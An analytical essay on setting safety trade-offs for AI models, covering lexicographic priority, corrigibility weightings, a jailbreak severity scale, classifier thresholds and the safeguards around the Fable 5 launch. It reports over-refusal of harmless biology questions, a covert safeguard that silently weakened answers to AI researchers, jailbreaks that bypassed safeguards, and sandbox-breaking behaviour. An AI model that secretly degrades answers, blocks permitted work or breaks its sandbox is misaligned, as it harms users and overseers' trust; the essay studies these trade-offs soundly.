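Gérard Debreu showed in *Representation of a Preference Ordering by a Numerical Function* (1954) that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order on two continuous measures, which means that no formula can score every option so that the better of any two always gets the higher score.

Suppose such a formula, V, existed. At any level of risk, a capability of 60 would score higher than a capability of 50, leaving a gap between the two values of V. The gaps for different levels of risk could not overlap, because every option with less risk must score above every option with more. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction, such as 7/3, that no other gap contains. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so V can't exist.

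Automatic tuning usually needs one number to maximise, and a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order only when the more important measure moves in steps. If WMDP scores move in steps of 0.1 points and MMLU scores range from 0 to 100, the weight on WMDP must be more than 1,000 times the weight on MMLU, so that the smallest step in risk outweighs the whole range of capability. Finer steps require a higher ratio. Anyone who finds such a ratio absurd has a reason to reject the strict order too.

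### Treating small differences as ties

A common fix is to treat two options as tied on risk if their risks differ by no more than a set tolerance. The next example uses three new invented models and a tolerance of 3 points.

| Model | Risk | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 |
| B | 32 | 55 |
| C | 34 | 60 |

- B beats A, because their risks differ by only 2 and B is more capable.
- C beats B for the same reason.
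- A beats C, because their risks differ by 4 and A's is lower.

Under this rule, therefore, no model is best, and an analyst who compares the models in pairs can get any of the three as the winner, depending on which pair comes first. If the analyst starts with A and B, C wins, because B beats A and then loses to C. Starting with B and C makes A the winner, and starting with A and C makes B the winner. A developer who only compares each new version with the current one could move from A to B to C without noticing that A beats C.

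Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and called it a lexicographic semiorder. In one experiment, people chose between gambles whose chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Several participants usually preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked nearly the same, but preferred the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in an earlier session, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

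Significance tests can cause the same problem. If an analyst calls two models tied whenever their risk scores don't differ significantly, model A may tie with model B, and B with model C, even though A and C differ significantly.

### Meeting a fixed level first

Cycles arise because the rule decides separately for each pair whether the risks are close enough. A risk ceiling avoids them because it compares every model with the same fixed level, r. With r = 33, A and B qualify and B wins. With r = 35, all three qualify and C wins.

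To include models that miss the level in the ranking, the analyst can replace each risk score R with the larger of R and r, then apply the lexicographic rule. With r = 33, the adjusted risks are 33, 33 and 34, and the ranking is B, A, C. With r = 25, no model meets the level, but the ranking still puts A first. A developer deciding whether to release anything must therefore check that the top-ranked model meets the level.

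Measuring the tolerance from the lowest risk on the list also prevents cycles, but it makes the result depend on which other models are listed. Among A, B and C, the lowest risk is 30, so the limit is 33 and B wins. Adding a model with a risk of 28 and a capability of only 20 lowers the limit to 31, and A wins.

A fixed level has its own drawback, because capability counts for nothing until a model meets that level. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert describe a more gradual approach, for agents that learn by trial and error, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. Their formula gives diminishing credit for gains on each objective and exponentially growing penalties for losses. One function with this shape is 1 − e^(−x), which turns a gain of 2 into +0.86 and a loss of 2 into −6.39.

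On a toy problem called BreakableBottles, an agent with this kind of trade-off found a solution faster than one that had to meet a safety threshold before considering performance. This result is limited evidence about language models. Smith and colleagues also warn of decision paralysis, in which an agent with many objectives and very cautious settings never acts.

### Arguments about strict priority

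The main argument for strict priority is that some harms should not be traded for any amount of convenience. A weighted sum can favour a model that makes a mass-casualty attack more likely if it saves enough people enough time, and many people would reject that trade however much time it saved. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) similarly argue that even a marginal loss of harmlessness can be ethically unacceptable on sensitive questions, such as those about self-harm, medicine and law.

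But losing capability can do more than inconvenience people. If a model can't help with virology, vaccine research may go more slowly, so either choice may put lives at risk. The argument is also about serious harms, which a tenth of a point on WMDP may not affect, so someone can refuse to trade lives for convenience and still accept a slightly higher score.

Weights are also easy to manipulate. A developer who wants to release a model can often find a weight that favours release, whereas two objectives can be put in only two orders. But the developer still chooses how to measure risk. In the SemEval contest, ranking the eligible teams by forgetting first gave different winners depending on which forgetting score was used. Adding a tolerance or a fixed level also brings back a number that someone can adjust.

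The main objection to strict priority is that it allows any loss of capability in exchange for a negligible gain in safety. If one model scores 30.0% on WMDP and 70% on MMLU, and another scores 29.9% and 30%, a safety-first rule selects the second. Defenders can answer that nobody should apply the rule to such small differences, but then they need a tolerance or a fixed level, and the priority is no longer strict.

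Uncertainty makes the objection harder to answer. Almost every decision about a model changes the probability of a catastrophe by a tiny amount, so an ordering that puts this probability first would never consider anything else. Defenders could instead give priority to a rule of conduct, such as never helping to design a weapon. Many models could follow such a rule completely, and the choice between them would then depend on their other qualities. This is a better reply, although no test can prove that a model will always follow the rule.

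*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) recommends hard constraints for safety but notes that they can cause over-refusal.

### Ordered preferences in training

Self-Priority Alignment (SPA) uses a strict order of objectives to train a model on pairs of answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved answer. SPA ranks the more harmless answer in a pair higher and compares helpfulness only if the harmlessness grades are equal. An answer graded 9 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness therefore beats one graded 8 and 9. SPA also leaves out pairs whose total difference in grades is below a minimum, so that the model doesn't train on trivial distinctions.

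Other parts of the method reduce the effect of this order. SPA keeps a prompt only if the improved answer gets higher grades than all the others on both measures, so the order of the objectives doesn't affect any pair that includes the improved answer. Training also gives more weight to pairs whose combined grades differ more. A pair with grades of (9, 3) and (8, 4) gets no weight because both answers total 12, even though the strict order ranks one above the other.

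The results show how far SPA is from a strict safety-first rule. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores, as judged by GPT-4o, on prompts from the safety dataset WildGuard.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.22 | 6.09 |
| Trained to imitate the preferred answers | 9.79 | 3.20 |
| SPA | 8.85 | 6.22 |

SPA dominates the original model, but a strict order would select the imitation-trained model, which is about half as helpful as SPA. On another dataset (SafeRLHF), a variant of SPA with a different training loss scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness, while SPA scored 9.90 and 7.14. A strict order would select the variant, losing 1.34 points of helpfulness to gain 0.06 points of harmlessness.

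Huang and colleagues aim to reach an acceptable level of harmlessness before improving helpfulness, which is the fixed-level rule. They also compared SPA with rival methods on SafeRLHF using a weighted sum in which one point of harmlessness was worth 5, 10 or 20 points of helpfulness. SPA scored highest at all three weights. On WildGuard, the imitation-trained model scored 9.79 for harmlessness and 3.20 for helpfulness, while SPA scored 8.85 and 6.22. The imitation-trained model would therefore beat SPA at any weight above about 3.2, so all three weights would favour a model that few people would want to use.

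The SafeRLHF comparison also contains a rare exact tie between SPA and a rival, which both scored 9.90 on harmlessness. Even a strict order would therefore rank them by helpfulness, where SPA scored higher, 7.14 to 6.17.

### Ordered utilities for an agent

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving an agent five objectives in order of priority:

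1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid effects that would be hard to reverse.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, U₁ to U₅, with weights α₁ to α₅. To make the sum behave like a strict order, each weight must be large enough that lower objectives can't outweigh a violation. For example, telling the truth earns +1 and lying earns −1, so a lie costs 2α₃. If the task utility lies between −B and B, a lie could gain at most α₄ from the fourth objective and 2Bα₅ from the task. The proof therefore requires

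2α₃ > α₄ + 2Bα₅

This approach works only if violations have a minimum size. For the fourth objective, the condition is α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) × α₅, where |c_min| is the smallest penalty that must outweigh the task. With B = 1 and α₅ = 1, α₄ must exceed 20 if the minimum penalty is 0.1, and 2,000 if it is 0.001. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough, which is the difficulty behind Debreu's result.

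Nayebi proves that in a simple one-round game, an agent that maximises this sum always waits for approval when it can, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. The agent can still be useful under this order, because many actions fully satisfy the higher objectives and it can choose among them by how well they do the task. Shutting itself down without being asked violates the top objective, so the agent can't satisfy the order just by doing nothing.

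In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate the five utilities. In the one-round game, the proven limit on the probability of failure grows in proportion to the errors in estimation and planning, and shrinks as the safety margins between the weights grow. The proof assumes fixed weights, and Nayebi lists automatic calibration of the gaps between them as future work. Corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee good results, because people can approve harmful actions. The proof that the agent benefits people assumes, among other things, that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever shutdown has the higher expected value.

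### A mixed rule for rating jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The levels run from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. An assessor scores four axes:

- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
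- breadth: how many different attack tasks it works for
- ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The assessor may then use their judgement to raise the level but not lower it.

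Capability gain takes strict priority over the other axes only when it is zero. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 on capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes, while another scores 4 on capability gain and 0, 1 and 1 on the others. The first has the higher total, 7 against 6, although it gives attackers much less new capability. A lexicographic rule that compared capability gain first would rank the second higher. But if the first jailbreak's capability gain fell from 1 to 0, it would drop to CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it was.

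Treating zero specially makes sense because Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores is like multiplying the underlying quantities. If a jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the product is zero however broad the jailbreak is. A sum of scores would still give it credit for breadth, which the stopping rule prevents.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

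The stopping rule also makes the result depend heavily on the baseline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reportedly bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's own tests found that several less capable models could do the same. On the CJS scale, that finding would support a low or zero rating for capability gain, so a developer rating its own model has an interest in which tools count as existing ones.

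If judgement can only raise the level, a developer can't argue a high total down afterwards, which limits this conflict of interest. Assessors can still correct a sum that understates a narrow but dangerous jailbreak. Anthropic, for example, lists the discovery of a critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique is unreliable. But assessors can't correct ratings that are too high. If they would raise 20% of ratings by one level and lower another 20% by one level, allowing only the increases raises the average by 0.2 levels. Too many inflated ratings would make it harder to tell which jailbreaks need attention first.

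Resilient Cyber also points out that the four axes leave out where people use the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter compares the draft with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, and argues that no single score is enough to set priorities. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own CVSS-style system in November.

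## Setting the threshold of a deployed safeguard

Setting a classifier's threshold to miss fewer harmful requests makes it flag more harmless ones. Developers can keep adjusting a classifier after launch, and Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models four times in the first five months.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_FN the cost of answering a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are

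- blocking: (1 − p) × C_FP
- answering: p × C_FN

Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is larger than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. Almost everything it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. The threshold can therefore be right even if a large share of the blocked requests are harmless.

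The harm from a miss is hard to estimate, partly because one answer is seldom enough to cause serious harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assumes, based on its most successful tester, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each independent step of a scientific project. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. On this view, a single miss does much less harm than a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject.

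A classifier's score is usually not p either, because harmful examples make up a much larger share of its training data than of real traffic. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and a request scores 0.99. The score then multiplies the odds of harm by 0.99/0.01 = 99. If one real request in 100,000 is harmful, the odds rise from 1:99,999 to 99:99,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

### When harmful requests are rare

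Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the developer can choose between two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 9 (90%) | 9.9 (99%) |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 (1%) | About 50,000 (5%) |
| Harmless requests blocked per catch | About 1,100 | About 5,000 |

The stricter threshold catches 0.9 more harmful requests on average and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each extra harmful request caught. The average of 5,000 in the last row is much lower because it includes the nine harmful requests that the looser threshold would have caught anyway.

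Tightening the threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 44,000 times as bad as a false positive. The cost rule gives the same answer. Of the requests that only the stricter threshold blocks, about 0.002% (0.9/40,000) are harmful, and the system should block these requests only if that share exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If 100 requests in a million were harmful instead of 10, the safeguard would block about 4,400 harmless requests for each extra harmful one it caught. Attackers disguise their requests, so developers can't measure this rate directly and should check whether their chosen threshold is still suitable across a plausible range of rates.

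### Why the test prompts matter

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a classifier called Jev in front of a small open language model. They used 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench test set, along with 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

| Threshold | AdvBench prompts answered, % | Harmful XSTest prompts answered, % | Safe XSTest prompts refused, % |
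|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 67.1 | 89.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.765 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 4.0 |

(The 0.8% follows from the rate for the two harmful sets combined.)

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 barely changed the results on AdvBench, but let through another 7% of the harmful XSTest prompts. Jev gave AdvBench prompts an average score of 0.98, so few were near either threshold, while the harmful XSTest prompts averaged 0.87. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that a looser threshold let through almost no additional harmful prompts.

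Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a more complicated system, which let the model answer prompts with intermediate scores and then had Jev check the answer. At their first settings, this system answered 5.6% of all harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of safe ones. The single threshold of 0.765 refused the same share of safe prompts and answered only 4.6% of harmful ones, so choosing a better threshold helped more than adding the second check. Tuning the complicated system lowered the share of harmful prompts it answered to 3.9%, but its advantage disappeared on prompts not used for tuning. On those prompts, thresholds chosen to refuse at most 10% of safe requests refused 14%, which is one reason to choose thresholds on separate data.

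One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe, so an "answered" prompt did not always produce harm.

The mix of prompts also understates how many harmless requests a strict threshold blocks for each harmful one it catches. In the test set, where 74% of the prompts were harmful, moving the threshold from 0.765 back to 0.50 prevents 16 answers to harmful prompts and refuses 17 more safe ones. If the error rates were the same in traffic with 10 harmful requests per million, the stricter threshold would catch about 0.22 more harmful requests per million and block about 68,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 300,000 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Real requests are seldom as misleading as XSTest's safe prompts, so the true ratio would be lower, but still far above one. Standard accuracy scores calculated on such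 a test set have the same problem.

### Moving a threshold or improving the classifier

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A better classifier can reduce both, just as a better unlearning method can extend the Pareto front. An analyst needs both error rates from before and after the change to tell which has happened.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. Sharma and colleagues' prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74% and let through fewer attacks on a sample of the testers' prompts. This is good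 evidence that the new classifier is better, although the testers had designed their attacks against the prototype and might have found weaknesses in the new version if they had attacked it directly.

Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. To set its thresholds, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within several limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations. This is a threshold rule that caps collateral damage instead of risk. It doesn't require an explicit estimate of C_FN, but the limits imply one.

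Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems on refusals, cost and serious vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability as serious if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
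| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The previous generation of classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, so attackers could get the model to reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. The exchange classifier reads both together. It had fewer vulnerabilities and refused fewer requests, but cost 50% more to run. Moving the threshold could not have achieved both improvements.

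The production system dominates the previous generation on all three measures, but not the two-stage system, which refuses slightly less. The evidence on vulnerabilities is thin, because testers found only one in the production system in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious vulnerabilities, where the old rate predicts about 19, and that difference is harder to attribute to luck.

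The production system uses little computing because it starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05%. Under the cost rule, the two stages need different thresholds. The probe can flag traffic much more readily because its false alarms only use a little more computing, while a false alarm from the whole system denies a user their answer.

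### Fable 5's launch and the complaints

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead.

The safety margin was deliberately wide, so the classifiers diverted almost every biology question and flagged requests that were probably harmless. Even so, Anthropic estimated that, on average, under 5% of sessions had any diversion.

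The rate was much higher than that average in some subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated outside study, tested Fable 5 on 15 harmless MMLU questions in each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

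One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test had only 15 questions per subject, so it can't show that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but it gives no sign that the classifier blocked school biology less often. No plausible weighting of misuse against wrongly blocked questions would justify blocking a question about giraffes if the classifier could reliably classify it as harmless. The best defence of the launch setting is that the classifier couldn't yet do so, and that Anthropic could narrow the margin later but could not undo a misuse.

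The safeguards quickly drew complaints. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

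The angriest complaints were about a different safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate was tiny, but each false positive could harm a user more than a visible refusal, because a user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened has no reason to look elsewhere.

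Anthropic reversed the policy within days and began visibly diverting these requests to Opus 4.8. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard, by Anthropic's account, could cover a narrower range of requests and produce very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The reversal accepted more false positives in exchange for less harm from each.

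### The July redeployment

When the US export controls took effect on June 12, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

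The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and the classifier could miss a much larger share of attacks that use others. The technique also exposed only routine defensive work, so blocking it was a weak reason to accept more false positives in everyday coding, unless the new classifier also stopped attacks that were more dangerous.

Anthropic then explained in more detail that the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk uses that professionals share with attackers, such as penetration testing. In penetration testing, a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The classifiers were meant to allow benign work such as debugging. Low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, fall between the high-risk and benign categories. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still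 blocked a large fraction as a safety margin, which it can adjust.

### Three rounds of loosening

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results and help students, but the classifier still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained little.

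In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. The model's system card describes a wider safety margin to match its greater cyber capabilities, with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

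Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The August and November changes together would have cut biology blocks to 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% of their level at launch if the biology figures were comparable, but they come from different models and possibly different mixes of requests.

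### What the published error rates show

The table sets out what Anthropic disclosed about each kind of error.

| Date | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| June launch | Diversions in under 5% of sessions | No universal cyber jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public contest |
| July | More harmless coding flagged, with no figure | One technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August | About 85% fewer biology diversions | Classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research |
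| September | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session | No critical jailbreak found |
| November | About 55% fewer blocks | Safeguards described as equally robust |

None of these figures is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flag or the share of all harmful requests that they miss. The launch figure of 5% counts sessions and includes correct diversions, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests and each request had the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would mean that the classifiers flagged only 0.26% of requests.

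Anthropic also describes the same reductions in different ways. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all interventions in another. It describes the 85% as a reduction in flags on harmless elementary biology and medical questions, whereas the August announcement applied it to all biology diversions. The difference hardly matters if almost every flagged request is harmless, but whether that is true depends on what counts as a false positive. When a company decides to allow vulnerability hunting, blocks that used to be correct become errors, and removing them looks like greater accuracy.

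When harmful requests are rare, a fall in the number of blocked requests is almost no evidence of how many harmful ones get through. Suppose the stricter classifier from the invented case, which catches 99% of harmful requests and has a 5% false positive rate, has to cut that rate by 85%, to 0.75%. Raising the threshold might lower the share of harmful requests caught to 88%, while retraining might keep it at 99%. Per million requests, the system would block about 7,509 with the higher threshold and 7,510 with retraining.

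The evidence supports different conclusions about each change. In July, Anthropic accepted more false positives to stop one technique, which is a trade-off even though it involved retraining. In August it built a new classifier, and the reported new rules and training data make a real improvement likely. But Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving towards more dangerous content, and without a miss rate outsiders can't tell how much the improvement and the boundary shift each contributed. The September change combined a more precise classifier with a more permissive policy. The November change was a clear improvement if the safeguards are as robust as before, but supporting that claim requires comparable miss rates.

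Publishing detailed results on the attacks a safeguard misses could help attackers find weak points. An overall miss rate on a private set of attacks would reveal much less, and Cunningham and colleagues published comparable figures for their own systems.

### Diverting instead of refusing

Anthropic could set a wide margin partly because most flagged users still got an answer. When a harmless request is diverted to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers and has some inconvenience. Suppose the loss is 1 for refusing a harmless request, 0.1 for giving it a weaker answer and 10,000 for missing a harmful one. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, minimising expected loss favours refusing when p is above about 0.01%, but diverting when p is above about 0.001%. A system that diverts can therefore have a stricter threshold.

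The weaker model might also help an attacker, which reduces the benefit of diverting. If its help causes harm with a cost of R, the rule becomes

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − R)

With R = 9,000, the threshold for diverting rises from 0.001% to about 0.01%, and diverting no longer has an advantage over refusing. The ideal fallback model is good at ordinary work in the subject and poor at the dangerous part. Anthropic now has Opus 4.8 answer flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answer flagged biology requests.

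Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and they scored 55.8% and 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a smaller gap for the next versions on a test of scientific research, 74.6% against 75.3%. These scores are averages over all tasks, including those that triggered no safeguard, so the loss on tasks that did trigger one was larger.

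Diversion also has to work wherever people use the model. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened, as it would have after a refusal. In the outside test with MMLU questions, the coding tool returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus. One such error can halt a longer automated job, so it may do much more harm than the loss of one answer.

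### Different thresholds for different users

With a single threshold, a virologist at a known laboratory faces the same restrictions as an anonymous stranger. Weighing the expected harm from missed misuse against the expected harm from false positives suggests setting different thresholds for them, because a vetted professional is less likely to intend harm and loses more from a false positive.

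Suppose a classifier's score multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 100, and the developer blocks requests with more than a 0.01% chance of being harmful.

- If 1 in 100,000 requests from the public is harmful, this request has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the system blocks it.
- If 1 in 10 million requests from vetted users is harmful, the same request has about a 0.001% chance, and the system allows it.

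Anthropic applies this idea through two programmes: security teams can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both groups can apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable without some of its safeguards. Approval in one subject need not extend to another. Under the plans Anthropic announced in June, biologists would get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

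A developer can also vary the operating point by task. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cyber programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. They get the model's skill at finding flaws without general access to its other cyber abilities.

Verified access reduces collateral damage only for people who can get it. Anthropic initially released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a virologist elsewhere was still subject to the public threshold. Students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. Verified access also adds a risk, because someone who steals an account or a dishonest employee can use a model with fewer safeguards.

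## Checking and reporting the choice

Every rule for choosing an operating point contains numbers that a reasonable person could have set differently, such as a weight, a floor or a classifier's threshold. Sensitivity analysis means varying those numbers and recording where the preferred option changes. If the preferred option changes only at values nobody would defend, the analyst can trust the choice. If it changes close to the value used, the analyst should say so and look for a better reason to prefer one option.

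### Varying the weights, limits and measures

With equal weights on the three SemEval measures, SHA256 led AILS-NTUA by only 0.005 before the MMLU floor excluded it. Suppose MMLU gets a weight of m and the other two measures share the rest equally. On those two, SHA256 averages 0.929 and AILS-NTUA 0.837, a lead of 0.092. AILS-NTUA leads by 0.168 on MMLU. The totals are equal when

(1 − m) × 0.092 = m × 0.168

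which gives m = 0.092 / 0.260 = 0.354. The contest used 0.333. It would be hard to argue that MMLU deserves 33% of the score but not 36%, so the weights alone are a poor reason to prefer SHA256.

The table applies the same analysis to three numbers, with all six teams included.

| Number varied | Value in the contest | Range in which AILS-NTUA wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on MMLU, no floor | 0.333 | 0.354 to 0.92 |
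| Weight on MMLU corrected for chance, no floor | Not used | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| MMLU floor, equal weights | 0.371 | 0.275 to 0.443 |

The official floor is well inside its range, so a slightly higher or lower floor would not have changed the winner. Correcting MMLU for chance also makes the result much less fragile, because one third is then far from either end of the range.

Two small changes to the weights can together change the ranking even when neither does alone. SHA256 stays ahead if the weight on MMLU rises to 0.34, or if the weight on membership inference rises to 0.38. If both rise, leaving 0.28 for the task aggregate, AILS-NTUA moves ahead.

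Changing the measures can have a larger effect than changing the weights. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge might leave out membership inference and average the other two scores. ZJUKLAB would then rank first with 0.708, ahead of AILS-NTUA and YNU with about 0.635 each and SHA256 with 0.620. But ZJUKLAB found in its own tests that its unlearned model had trouble with simple questions about common knowledge, so this developer would need another measure to replace membership inference.

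### Varying the evaluation method

The leading methods in the 2023 NeurIPS competition kept their ranks through several changes to the evaluation. After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues remeasured forgetting quality with 20 estimates per method, each using 1,024 unlearned and 1,024 retrained models. The most careful version of this evaluation used new models for every estimate, which required training 20,480 models on the full data and another 20,480 without the forget set. Training 1,024 of each and reusing them gave similar scores and the same ranking.

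The exception was the version that needed the least compute, which started every unlearning run from the same trained model. It underrated a method called Fanchuan, perhaps because Fanchuan adds no random noise of its own, so its results vary too little when every run starts from the same model. The contest had used this version, with only one estimate per entry.

These results don't conflict with the SemEval example, because the NeurIPS variations changed how precisely the organisers estimated one quantity, while the SemEval variations changed the weight given to each quantity. When Triantafillou and colleagues instead measured forgetting with a simple membership-inference test, the ranking of the methods changed, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

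The ranking of methods may also change with the task. On a second dataset, of handwritten letters and digits, an older method that assigns random labels beat some of the top entries after light tuning. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best settings for one language model or dataset often fail on another. A developer who changes the base model should therefore repeat the comparison.

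### The best of many runs

The best score among many runs is partly luck. Suppose 20 runs are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be 1.87 points too high on average. The average error in the highest score is 0.85 points for 3 runs, 1.49 for 9 and 2.00 for 27.

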